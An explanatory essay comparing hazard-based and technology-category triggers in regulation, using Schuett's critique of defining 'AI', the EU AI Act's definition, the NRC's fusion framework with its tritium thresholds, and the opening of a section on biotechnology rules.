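# Regulating AI by hazard or by technology category

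## How a rule decides what it covers

The scope of a regulation is the set of things, people and activities it applies to. Every regulation contains a test that determines its scope. Some tests name a technology, such as a nuclear reactor or a genetically modified organism. Others depend on the harm a thing can do, how much of it there is, what people do with it, or who is responsible for it. Two products with the same dangers can fall under different laws when the test is based on something other than danger. Regulators of fusion energy, biotechnology and chemicals have all had to choose among these tests. Lawmakers now face the same choice with artificial intelligence (AI), a term that covers spam filters, credit scores, self-driving cars and general-purpose chatbots.

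### Triggers, obligations, hazards and risks

Suppose a town requires a fence around every outdoor swimming pool more than 30 centimetres deep. The rule's *trigger* is the test for what it covers, in this case whether something is an outdoor swimming pool more than 30 centimetres deep. Its *obligation* is what it requires for anything it covers, in this case a fence. The town council can change one without changing the other. It could keep the trigger but require an alarm instead of a fence, or keep the fence requirement but extend the trigger to garden ponds. A complaint that a law is "too strict" may be about its trigger or its obligation, and the remedy depends on which.

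Obligations also vary in how specific they are. For the most capable AI systems, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a broad principle (the systems should be safe and secure) with a specific rule (developers must test for dangerous abilities under a set protocol). Specific rules are easier to enforce but go out of date sooner.

A *hazard* is a harm that a thing can cause, whether or not anyone is exposed to it, such as a small child drowning in a pool. *Risk* combines hazard with exposure, and means how likely the harm is in actual conditions and how bad it would be. A pool on an estate that no child ever visits has the same hazard as a pool beside a nursery, but a much lower risk. A fence reduces the exposure without changing the hazard, whereas draining the pool removes the hazard. The difference matters for drafting because an inspector can judge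 the hazard by looking at the pool alone, but has to look at the neighbourhood too to judge the risk, which changes when a family with a toddler moves in next door.

The council could have used several kinds of trigger. "Swimming pool" is a *technology category*, a class defined by what a thing is or how it is made. A trigger based on intrinsic hazard would cover any standing water in which a small child could drown, including ponds and water butts. A trigger based on quantity could use depth or volume. One based on use might cover only pools that admit paying guests, and one based on the firm responsible might cover every hotel company above a certain turnover. The town's by-law combines a category with a quantity, as real laws often do.

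The by-law uses depth because nobody can directly measure a pool's capacity to drown a child. Depth is a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for the hazard the rule is meant to address. Lawmakers like proxies because an owner needs to know before digging whether the by-law will apply, and an inspector needs an easy check that should give the same answer when another inspector does it. With a new technology, the hazard itself may also be in dispute, or may become clear only after someone has been harmed. But a proxy can fail to match the hazard, and people under the rule have a reason to exploit the mismatch. For example, an owner who builds a pool 29 centimetres deep avoids the by-law but makes hardly anyone safer.

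A trigger is *over-inclusive* when it covers things that need no regulation, such as a rooftop pool behind two locked doors. It is *under-inclusive* when it misses things that do need it, such as a deep ornamental pond. Most triggers are both. For example, if 5 of 100 AI models are dangerous and a trigger covers 20 models, including 4 of the dangerous ones, it covers 16 models unnecessarily and misses 1 dangerous one.

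| Invented example | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the trigger | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Outside the trigger | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The trigger misses one of the five dangerous models, and 16 of the 20 models it covers are harmless. Most of the covered models are harmless because dangerous models are rare, even though the trigger excludes 79 of the 95 harmless ones, or about 83 percent. If lawmakers widen the trigger to cover the fifth dangerous model, they may also bring in dozens of harmless ones. If they narrow it to exclude the 16 harmless models, they may miss another dangerous one.

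How serious each error is depends on the obligation. If developers of covered models only have to send in a short form, 16 needless forms are a small burden. But if they have to wait a year for a licence, the burden is heavy, and whether it is justified depends on what the missed model could do.

### Models, systems and compute

Triggers for AI can attach to a model or to a system, which are different things. The most widely used kind of AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, which is the plan of calculation that uses them to turn an input into an output. During *training*, a computer adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the outputs fit a body of data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and some AI laws use it as a proxy for a model's capability. *Inference*,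 in engineering, means running the trained model on new inputs. *Distillation* means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain much of the stronger one's ability this way, so its own training compute may be a poor guide to what it can do.

A system is what people use. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that the boundary between the two terms was unclear. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and returns outputs to it, and the configuration that joins these parts. Under these definitions, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation are part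 of the system, not the model, as is a database in which the system looks up documents. The European Union's AI Act, the general AI law that entered into force in August 2024, makes nearly the same distinction. Under recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

The border between models and systems matters in practice because the Act gives model providers and system providers different duties. Sun and colleagues also cite the Italian data protection authority's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, imposed over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures for users, which changed the system but may have left the data embedded in the model.

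### Schuett's case against "AI" as a trigger

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett argued that lawmakers should not use the term "AI" to decide what a law covers. In his view, they should use it only if they can define it well enough for legal purposes, and he doubts that anyone can. He later revised the paper to take account of the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act.

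He defines "well enough" through six requirements, which he derives from higher law and good drafting practice. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because the EU's principle of proportionality forbids measures that go further than their purpose needs. It must not be under-inclusive, because a law ought to achieve its purpose. It must be precise and understandable to satisfy the EU principle of legal certainty and the American doctrine under which courts strike down laws whose meaning people must guess at. As a matter of good practice, officials should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they typically have, and it should remain usable as technology advances.

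Schuett then checks existing definitions against the list. Many of them compare machines with people. Marvin Minsky, for example, defined AI in 1969 as the science of getting machines to do what would take intelligence in a human. Researchers do not agree on what human intelligence is, so this definition does little to clarify what counts as AI. Other definitions are based on achieving goals. These cover a program that plays board games, which needs no regulation, but read literally they would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because it fails at its goal.

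One objection is that statutes contain many vague words and courts still manage to apply them. Schuett answers that vagueness comes in degrees and that "AI" is among the vaguest terms. If the courts had to define it, judges would face the same problem that the drafters failed to solve. He concedes that lawyers in common-law countries, who are used to courts building up definitions case by case, may mind this less than he does.

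Schuett would have lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and name its causes instead of using the term. A cause may be a technical approach, an application or a capability. One such approach is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards and may find loopholes in the reward. Facial recognition is an application, and capabilities include moving physical objects and making decisions without human involvement. Schuett scores these kinds of definition against the same six requirements and admits that the scoring is subjective. In the table, "yes" means a definition of that kind meets the requirement.

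| Requirement | The term "AI" | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The alternative improves on the term "AI" mainly in precision and ease of use. It is no better at avoiding under-inclusion, and it avoids over-inclusion only when it defines scope by application. The term "AI" is more flexible than a definition based on technical approaches, since developers may abandon today's methods.

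Schuett's remedy is to combine elements. His example is a law covering facial recognition systems that are built by supervised learning (training on labelled examples) and used for law enforcement. Each added condition narrows what the law covers, which reduces over-inclusion but cannot reduce under-inclusion and may make it worse. If a police force used face-matching software trained another way, the law would not apply, even though a wrongly identified suspect would suffer the same harm.

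Schuett also considers future systems that match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Naming applications helps less with these systems, because they have no particular application, and he expects rules to rely more on capabilities.

### The EU definition put to the test

The EU nevertheless limited its rules to "AI systems". The 2021 draft defined AI by reference to an annex of techniques, which included statistical methods, and listed high-risk applications in a further annex. Schuett called the term an "empty shell" and thought that the annexes determined what the draft covered, much as he recommended. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) recounts how EU institutions then put forward diverging definitions during negotiations. Critics objected that the annex of techniques would cover a great deal of conventional software, and negotiators dropped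 the annex. The term can therefore no longer be defended as an empty shell. In the final Act, the definition itself has to determine what counts as AI, with help from a recital that mentions machine learning and logic-based methods in general terms.

Under Article 3(1) an AI system is a machine-based system, designed to operate with some autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split this definition into seven elements, most of which exclude very little. Every computer is machine-based. A system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. A program that takes typed input and produces an output by itself is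 autonomous enough. The main limit is therefore inference, which the Act defines more broadly than engineers do, to include the building phase, when a system derives a model from data.

The Commission counts a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an AI system, along with an old-fashioned expert system that reasons from rules supplied by doctors. It excludes an ordinary spreadsheet and a forecast that always predicts the historical average. Other examples are harder to reconcile. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques of AI, yet excludes a chess program that searches for moves by a classic method. It also treats long-established use as a sign that a system does no more than basic data processing. This comes close to adopting as guidance the computer scientist John McCarthy's remark, quoted by Schuett, that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any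 more". The Commission concedes that neither an exhaustive list nor an automatic test is possible. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of "AI system".

An experiment in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) shows most clearly how much depends on the word "infers." Poretschkin built two credit scorecards from the same public records of 150,000 borrowers. A scorecard gives an applicant points for traits such as income and past late payments, and the total indicates how likely the applicant is to repay. Both scorecards used logistic regression, a long-established statistical formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. An algorithm chose which traits to keep and where to cut each into bands for one scorecard, while people made those choices for the other by studying tables of default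 rates.

The automated and hand-built scorecards gave nearly the same results. The automated one reached 0.8517 and the hand-built one 0.8502 on a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An applicant with one payment 30 to 59 days late lost 13 points on the automated card and 14 on the hand-built one.

Their legal positions are not the same. Poretschkin grades systems by how far data, as opposed to people, shape the path from input to output:

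- At level 0 people fix everything.
- At level 1 data only set the numerical values in a formula that people chose.
- At level 2 data select among ready-made alternatives.
- At level 3 data build the structure of the decision.
- At level 4, the level of deep neural networks, data determine even the features the system works with.

The Act requires a capability to infer, which levels 3 and 4 have and level 0 lacks. Levels 1 and 2 are unclear. The automated scorecard is at level 3 and the hand-built one is at level 1. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a great deal of regulation may depend on whether a scorecard has this capability.

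The Commission's guidance places certain systems connected with logistic regression outside the Act's definition because they can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. This conflicts with Recital 12 of the Act, which treats the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing. Poretschkin finds two readings possible. Either level 1 falls outside the Act, or fitting a formula to data already counts as inference and the Act covers both scorecards.

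The narrower reading makes the trigger easy to avoid. Poretschkin finds that a scorecard loses its capability to infer when an expert replaces all of the algorithm's bands with their own. A lender could then take its scorecard outside the Act by paying an analyst to redraw the bands, and rejected applicants would notice no difference. Officials also can't tell from the finished scorecard whether the Act covers it. The final formula is logistic regression in both cases, so they have to reconstruct the whole development process. By Schuett's standards, the definition is flexible but does poorly on precision and practicability.

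### Does a broad definition do any harm?

Many lawyers would say that little of this matters. The Act's outer definition is wide, but its heavy duties apply to only a few narrow groups of systems, and the Commission states that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under it. The law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep". The firm argues that the technology behind the highly regulated uses will often count as AI on any reading of the definition, and that for other uses the question is largely academic.

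This is a good answer to the charge of over-inclusion, but one duty does apply to everything the wide definition covers. Those who provide or deploy any AI system must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to handle such systems sensibly. A draft recital in a 2026 document of the Council of the EU described this uniform duty as ineffective and an added burden, particularly for smaller enterprises, and proposed placing it on governments and the Commission instead. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since July 2026, kept the duty on companies but softened it so that it does not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. It changed other definitions in Article 3 but not that of "AI system".

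A wide definition of AI can also displace national law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that the draft set harmonised rules for all AI systems but placed obligations on far fewer of them. Member states lose the power to legislate in a field that EU law fully harmonises, so a wide definition could stop a national parliament from regulating systems on which the EU had placed no duties. Their analysis concerns the draft, but the final Act still combines a wide definition with narrow duties.

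The reply works much less well for under-inclusion. Later tiers can release things that the outer trigger covers, but they cannot bring in things that it left out. In the invented example, a second test might free the 16 harmless models among the 20 and keep the 4 dangerous ones, but the fifth dangerous model would still be outside. The hand-built scorecard may be left out in the same way, since the list of high-risk uses applies only to what is already an AI system. Public registers of algorithms can have the same gap. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) relays a warning from Soizic Pénicaud and the organisation IA Ciudadana that if the definition excludes automation by hand-written rules, fixed formulas that score people or decide their eligibility will be missing from the EU's database and from any national register that borrows the definition. A benefits office could then use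 such a formula to refuse claims without having to list it, even if many of the refusals were wrong.

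## Fusion: from reactor rules to radioactive-material rules

No company yet sells electricity from nuclear fusion, but in 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, decided not to treat fusion plants as reactors. Whether a plant counts as a reactor determines who licenses it, whether it must go through a mandatory hearing and how much of it a foreign investor may own. NRC staff had recommended sorting fusion plants by hazard, but the agency's five commissioners put them all in an existing legal category.

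### What can go wrong in a fusion machine

Existing nuclear power plants run on fission. A neutron splits a heavy atom, usually uranium-235, releasing heat and more neutrons, which split more atoms. Operators have to keep this chain reaction steady and be able to stop it. Even after it stops, the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat, called decay heat. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material.

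Fusion joins light atoms together. The best-studied fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which the machine heats into a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The plasma must stay extremely hot and confined, so the reaction stops if the equipment maintaining those conditions fails. A fusion machine has no chain reaction that could run away and no solid fuel core that could melt. In its proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), the NRC also says it does not expect decay heat in the machine's structure to require emergency cooling systems.

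Tritium is one of the main hazards that remain. It is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years. Because it is a form of hydrogen, it seeps through hot metal and can become part of drinking water. A power plant would have to make its own tritium by letting neutrons strike lithium in a "blanket" around the plasma. Neutrons also make the surrounding structure radioactive, which is called activation, and the amount of activated material grows as the machine runs. The plasma wears away the inner wall and leaves radioactive dust. Workers need shielding from neutrons and gamma rays during operation, and the activated parts eventually need disposal.

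These hazards are small in today's experiments and much larger in a power plant, according to the NRC's independent advisers on reactor safety, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022), in a letter headed *Draft SECY White Paper on Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems*. The committee put decay heat in a deuterium-tritium power plant at between 0.01 and 1 megawatt per cubic metre, with the highest values in the armour facing the plasma. The figure for ordinary water-cooled reactors is about 0.5 to 1. The committee wrote that whether any structure would melt depends on the design. A few months later the Fusion Caucus (2023), a group of members of Congress, listed "no chance of a meltdown" among fusion's benefits in a letter to the NRC, which is true of a reactor-style meltdown of fuel, although parts of a fusion machine's wall might still melt.

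### Two existing categories

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC's main statute, defines a "utilization facility" to include equipment specially suited to using atomic energy in a way that could "affect the health and safety of the public". *Licensing and Regulating Fusion Energy Systems* (2022), a draft NRC staff wrote for the advisory committee, concluded that a fusion plant could qualify. But the NRC's regulations define a utilization facility chiefly as a nuclear reactor, and a reactor as a device that sustains a fission chain reaction. The agency had thus narrowed Congress's definition, which depended partly on potential harm, to a technology category that excluded fusion.

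The other candidate was "byproduct material", which covers radioactive material that reactors and particle accelerators create. The rules for it, in Part 30 of the NRC's regulations, apply to things as different as portable gauges and panoramic irradiators, which typically hold 1 to 5 million curies of cobalt-60. (A curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second.) Like an accelerator, a fusion machine speeds up charged particles in a vacuum and gives off radiation. The fit is imperfect because the NRC's definition of an accelerator refers to energies usually above 1 million electronvolts, and most particles in a fusion plasma have less, although staff pointed out that the products of the reaction have more. Several states, including California and Wisconsin, had already licensed fusion research under their own radioactive-material programmes.

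### The three options

Staff put three options to the commissioners in January 2023. Their 2022 draft had set out the case for and against each.

One option was for the NRC to treat every fusion plant as a **utilization facility**, the legal category it uses for reactors. It was already writing Part 53, a new set of reactor rules meant to suit any technology, and staff thought it could adapt them for fusion. This option would also have brought the closest scrutiny, which would be valuable if fusion plants proved more dangerous than their developers expected. But staff noted that the hazards of the designs they knew of looked more like those of other byproduct-material sites. Utilization facilities must also meet requirements that Congress devised with fission in mind, including special accident insurance, limits on foreign ownership and mandatory hearings. The states would have lost their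 role, because under federal law only the NRC can license utilization facilities.

The NRC would need only a limited new rule to regulate fusion as byproduct material, because the requirements in Part 30 already scale from gauges to irradiators. Fusion could follow the same path as irradiators, which the agency licensed case by case from the 1960s until it wrote dedicated rules for them in 1993. The drawback was that staff expected large fusion plants might need special licence conditions for emergency planning, security, tritium losses and waste. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards feared that these conditions would build up into a patchwork resembling the reactor rules, and that in the meantime designers might not be held to a rigorous enough standard under the byproduct rules.

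Under the **hybrid** option, less hazardous machines would come under the byproduct rules and more hazardous ones under the reactor-style rules. The committee favoured this option. It suggested that a byproduct licence would be suitable if a site had less than about 10 grams of tritium in active use and activation below 0.1 displacements per atom, meaning that neutrons had knocked atoms out of place, on average, once for every ten atoms in the material. The committee argued that this would match the rules to the danger and give the NRC time to learn from small machines before it wrote rules for big ones.

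Only the hybrid would have used hazard to decide which rules applied. Its threshold was hard to set because fusion designs differ in their fuels and in how much activation they produce, and nobody had run one at the scale of a power plant. Staff warned in their draft that the criteria would be hard to develop, and that a developer might not know for some time which rules it would face. The Breakthrough Institute (2023), a research organisation that supports nuclear power, objected in a white paper that the threshold was undefined.

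### The commissioners' decision

Staff recommended the hybrid anyway, but all five commissioners voted for the byproduct option, as the law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *NRC Commissioners vote on regulatory framework for fusion*. They voted between 7 February and 31 March 2023, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2023), and the decision followed on 13 April.

In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-23-0001*, Bradley Crowell reasoned that the fusion machines then in development were unlikely to meet the statutory definition of a utilization facility, and that fixing criteria in a rule could create enough uncertainty to hold the technology back. He acknowledged the advisory committee's support for the hybrid approach but was persuaded that Part 30 could scale up where necessary.

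David Wright, in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-23-0001*, tied his vote to six characteristics that staff had identified:

- The machine contains no fissionable material.
- Its reactions stop without intervention when something goes wrong.
- It needs no active cooling after shutdown to keep radioactive material confined.
- A credible accident, or sabotage, would give a person offsite a dose of less than 1 rem.
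- Fusion cannot continue without working equipment to sustain it.
- The machine does not make material for nuclear weapons and nobody could readily adapt it to do so.

Wright wanted any machine with all six characteristics to come under the byproduct rules, and staff to return to the commissioners if they found a design without them. This is a fairly precise hazard test. *Staff Requirements* (Clark, 2023), the formal instruction from the agency's secretary, was looser. It required staff to notify the commissioners if a future design had hazards "sufficiently beyond those of near-term fusion technologies", but did not list the characteristics.

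So the NRC kept a technology trigger and moved fusion from the edge of one category into another. A fusion machine comes under Part 30 because it uses or produces byproduct material, whether it holds a milligram of tritium or a kilogram. Hazard affects the obligations, since a site with more radioactive material may have to set aside money for decommissioning, prepare an emergency plan or add security.

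This arrangement makes the boundary between categories less important. Under the committee's version of the hybrid, a plant with 11 grams of tritium would have faced reactor-style rules while one with 9 grams avoided them, so designers would have had a strong reason to stay below the threshold. Part 30 has thresholds too, but crossing one adds only a particular duty. The disadvantage is that no amount of tritium automatically moves a plant into the reactor rules, so the NRC would have to decide to do so.

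### The ADVANCE Act and the 2026 proposal

Congress wrote the new classification into law in the ADVANCE Act, which the president signed on 9 July 2024. The Act defines a "fusion machine" as a machine that transforms atomic nuclei through fusion and captures and uses the products, regardless of its fuel or design. It also replaced "fusion reactor" with "fusion machine" in a 2019 law that had grouped fusion with advanced reactors.

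The Act also closed a gap. Material from an accelerator had counted as byproduct material only if someone produced it for use in commerce, medicine or research. Tritium that a plant breeds for fuel meets that condition, but a steel wall that becomes radioactive near the plasma arguably does not, because its radioactivity is an unwanted side effect. The Act drops the condition for fusion machines, so the law now covers the wall too.

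The NRC published its proposed rule on 26 February 2026. The rule would adopt the Act's definition and treat fusion machines as a kind of particle accelerator, though existing guidance for accelerators would not apply to them. An applicant would have to describe the machine in general terms and explain its radiation-safety organisation, staff training, operating and emergency procedures, inspection and maintenance, and method of tracking radioactive material. An applicant whose design did not fit some of these headings could explain the differences and show how the machine would still be safe. Most applicants would also have to submit an environmental report. The NRC estimates a net benefit of only about $1.4 million, partly because the rule mostly clarifies existing requirements.

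States would do most of the licensing. Under agreements with the NRC, 39 states regulate some radioactive materials themselves, and 38 of those agreements cover the kind that fusion machines produce. These states would have to adopt a definition of "fusion machine" nearly identical to the NRC's, but would have more freedom over what applications must contain. In June 2026, Tennessee became the first state to write its own fusion framework (World Nuclear News, *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations*, 2026). By 1 September it had used the framework to license Type One Energy (World Nuclear News, *Tennessee issues licence for fusion plant*, 2026).

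The federal rule is still a proposal. Public comment closed in late May 2026, and the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, does not expect the final version until 2027. The 2019 law requires the NRC to finish by 31 December 2027.

### Two grams of tritium

Duties under Part 30 grow with the quantity of radioactive material, as the emergency-planning rules show. The NRC's *§ 30.72 Schedule C* lists a threshold for each radioactive substance, above which an applicant must consider whether it needs an emergency plan. The threshold for tritium, which appears as hydrogen-3, is 20,000 curies.

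The listed amount, 20,000 curies, is about 2.1 grams of tritium. A gram of tritium contains about 2.0 × 10²³ atoms, and with a half-life of 12.3 years, about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ of them decay each second. One curie is 3.7 × 10¹⁰ decays per second, so a gram is roughly 9,600 curies. The NRC's proposed rule rounds this to 10,000 curies per gram, which makes the listed amount 2 grams, a little less than the weight of a US one-cent coin.

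Under section 30.32(i) of the regulations, an applicant that wants to hold more than this in unsealed form must submit either an emergency plan or an evaluation showing that a release would give a person offsite no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), or 5 rem to the thyroid. The 1-rem limit applies to the "effective dose equivalent", which combines the doses to different organs, weighted by how much harm each does. One rem is about what an American receives from natural background radiation in three years.

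The Schedule C amount is a simple proxy for hazard, since an official needs to know only which substance the applicant will hold and how much. The dose evaluation takes more work but comes closer to measuring risk, because it depends on how much could escape and how it would spread. Schedule C is still a much finer proxy than a word like "reactor". Its limits range from 2 curies for americium-241 to 6 million for krypton-85, much as chemical law sets different quantity thresholds for different substances. Its rule for mixtures adds together the percentage of each limit that a site holds. A site with 15,000 curies of tritium and 2,000 curies of cobalt-60 has 75 percent of the 20,000-curie tritium limit and 40 percent of the 5,000-curie cobalt-60 limit. Because these add up to more than 100 percent, the applicant has to consider an emergency plan even though the site is below both limits.

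The 2026 fusion proposal keeps both the 20,000-curie figure and the 1-rem test, but other changes to Part 30 are under way. *Material Changes* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a separate, wide-ranging NRC proposal of 18 May 2026 to amend the byproduct rules.

The next table compares the Schedule C amount with other quantities of tritium, at the NRC's rounded rate of 10,000 curies per gram.

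| Quantity of tritium | Curies | Grams | Multiple of Schedule C amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule C amount | 20,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Limit for byproduct licensing suggested by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | 100,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Amount that near-term commercial machines could exceed, according to the NRC | 1 million | 100 | 50 |
| Inventories that US developers have told the NRC to expect | 5–10 million | 500–1,000 | 250–500 |
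| Expected maximum at ITER, the international fusion experiment in France | 40 million | 4,000 | 2,000 |

A commercial plant that burns tritium will almost certainly far exceed the threshold in the first test, so the dose evaluation will decide whether it needs a plan. Schedule C assumes that half of a site's tritium could escape in an accident, which would be 500 grams for a plant with a kilogram. The advisory committee calculated that a worst-case release must stay below about 50 grams to avoid an evacuation under federal guidelines. The operator would therefore have to show that far less than half could escape, for instance because the tritium is divided among separate sealed systems.

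### The British exemption

The United Kingdom also excluded fusion from its reactor rules, but did so more simply. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a nuclear power station needs a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation. The Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion energy facilities from this requirement. In England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive regulate fusion instead, and they also oversaw the Joint European Torus, a large experiment near Oxford that used tritium.

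Power Magazine reports that the American rule, if the NRC finalises it, would make the United States the second country with a framework specific to fusion, after the UK. Both countries kept fusion out of their reactor rules by naming the technology, and neither set a limit on tritium or activation above which those rules would apply. The main difference is that British plants will deal with national regulators, while most American ones will apply to a state.

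### Larger plants and other objections

The NRC says it designed its proposal for "near-term" fusion machines. The term refers to a set of characteristics, not a date, and these closely follow the first five on Wright's list. The characteristics appear in the NRC's explanation of its proposal, but the statutory definition of a fusion machine contains no such limits. A plant that needed active cooling after shutdown would lack one of the characteristics but still be a fusion machine under the ADVANCE Act.

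Such a plant may not be far off. In their 2022 draft, staff reported the industry's view that nobody was planning commercial facilities with large tritium inventories. By 2026 developers were telling the NRC to expect 500 to 1,000 grams, which is 50 to 100 times the advisory committee's suggested limit. The committee also calculated that a power plant, which is what developers hope to sell, would consume about 56 kilograms of tritium a year for every gigawatt of heat it produced, or roughly 150 grams a day.

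The NRC replies that it has enough authority to deal with unexpected hazards case by case. It can demand more information from an applicant, attach conditions to a licence and refuse a licence if it is not satisfied that the public would be safe. The history of irradiators gives this reply some support. For about three decades, the NRC licensed irradiators with five million curies of cobalt-60 without dedicated rules. That is 1,000 times the Schedule C amount for cobalt-60, a larger multiple than developers expect for tritium. But the comparison is imperfect because an irradiator's cobalt stays in sealed metal capsules, while a fusion plant's tritium circulates through pumps, pipes and hot walls.

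That circulation makes tritium difficult to count. A licensee must report the loss of 1 curie (about a tenth of a milligram) immediately if people outside the controlled area could be exposed, and must report more than 10 millicuries (about a millionth of a gram) if it is still missing after 30 days. No operator can track a kilogram that closely while the machine is breeding tritium, burning it and absorbing it into its walls. One state has already exempted a licensee from its version of the rule, and the NRC has asked whether it should raise the thresholds. In *The Fusion Framework*, the Breakthrough Institute supports the choice of Part 30 but calls fixed inventory thresholds a poor fit for this fuel cycle. The uncertainty matters more for theft, because tritium has uses in nuclear weapons, than for emergency planning, where a gram more or less in a kilogram hardly changes the dose. Even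 so, tritium can be measured in an agreed unit, and it is far from clear that the hazards of AI can be measured in a comparable way.

The objection about safeguards also concerns nuclear weapons, because neutrons from a fusion machine could turn uranium into plutonium. Crowell raised the possibility of covert misuse and asked staff to address it in the rule. The NRC decided that new export controls were unnecessary because the Department of Commerce already controls exports of fusion machines and international safeguards apply as soon as anyone uses a machine to irradiate nuclear material. The Breakthrough Institute still sees a gap. The NRC's answer covers operators who declare their uranium, but not the covert misuse that Crowell raised.

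The institute also criticises the treatment of emergency plans. The NRC would require a fusion plant that passes the 1-rem test to have procedures for emergencies within the site, but not an offsite plan. The NRC's proposed Part 57 for fission reactors would be stricter. The institute suggests requiring at least a simple plan from everyone.

Waste poses a different problem because developers have not yet chosen many of the materials that will become radioactive. The NRC's tables for classifying low-level waste reflect the waste it expected in the early 1980s and may omit substances that fusion will produce. For now, the agency proposes that licensees either show that their waste fits an existing class or send it to a disposal site that has assessed the danger to someone who later digs into the waste by accident. The projected dose to that person could not exceed 0.5 rem a year. The Breakthrough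 Institute objects that the NRC is making this interim arrangement before it finishes revising its general rules on waste disposal.

Many of these problems may eventually need rules written for fusion alone. The Breakthrough Institute took that view in *The NRC Picks a Regulatory Pathway for Fusion* (2023), judging the byproduct approach sufficient for near-term machines but not for the long run. NRC staff had mentioned the same possibility in their 2022 draft, provisionally numbering such rules Part 38. The rules could include the hazard thresholds that the commissioners declined to set in 2023, and by then the NRC would have operating data from fusion plants to base them on.

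## Biotechnology: how an organism was made, or what it is

The dispute over fusion was about which existing category a new machine belonged in. Regulators of genetically modified crops have spent four decades on the more basic question of whether a rule should apply because of the technique that produced an organism or because of the organism itself. A *process-based* rule applies when breeders use a particular technique, such as inserting DNA from another species, while a *product-based* rule applies when the organism has particular traits, such as resistance to a disease, however it was produced. The European Union has mostly used process-based rules, and Canada has used a product-based one. The United States adopted the product-based principle in 1986, but its main rule for crops has worked much like a process-based one.

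### One trait, three techniques

Canola, an oilseed crop, shows how much the choice matters. Some herbicides kill plants by blocking an enzyme they need to make certain amino acids. A small change in the gene for that enzyme can protect a crop, so a farmer can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Three breeders could each give canola this tolerance in a different way.

The first breeder soaks seeds in a chemical that causes random mutations, grows thousands of plants, sprays them and keeps the survivors. Most breeders regard this old technique, called mutation breeding, as conventional. The second alters a single letter of the canola's own gene using gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place. The third inserts a resistant version of the gene from tobacco. Biologists call the third plant *transgenic* because it contains genetic material from a species it cannot cross with.

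The main hazards are the same for all three. Stray plants that come up in next year's wheat will survive spraying, and farmers who rely on one herbicide will encourage weeds that resist it. Each technique can also have unplanned effects. The inserted tobacco gene might interrupt another gene, the editing tool might cut in the wrong place, and the chemical will almost certainly cause many mutations besides the useful one.

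The next table compares how five sets of rules would treat the three plants. "GMO rules" are the EU's rules for genetically modified organisms.

| Rules | Mutation breeding | Gene editing | Inserted tobacco gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Agriculture, now | Not covered | Usually not covered | Usually covered |
| US Department of Agriculture, under its 2020 rule | Not covered | Exempt | Covered by a review process |
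| EU, until July 2028 | Exempt | Full GMO rules | Full GMO rules |
| EU, from July 2028 | Exempt | GMO rules with adjustments | Full GMO rules |
| Canada, if the trait is new to canola there | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Only Canada treats the three plants alike. The other jurisdictions exempt the plant made by mutation breeding, although it has the same tolerance and probably the most unplanned mutations.

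### The American plant-pest trigger

The US government's 1986 Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology divided regulation among three agencies under existing laws. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes the framework's central principle as regulating products according to their characteristics and potential risks rather than the processes used to develop them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those that a plant produces in its own tissues. The Food and Drug Administration oversees food and feed, and runs a voluntary consultation for foods from engineered plants. The Department of Agriculture protects plant health through its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

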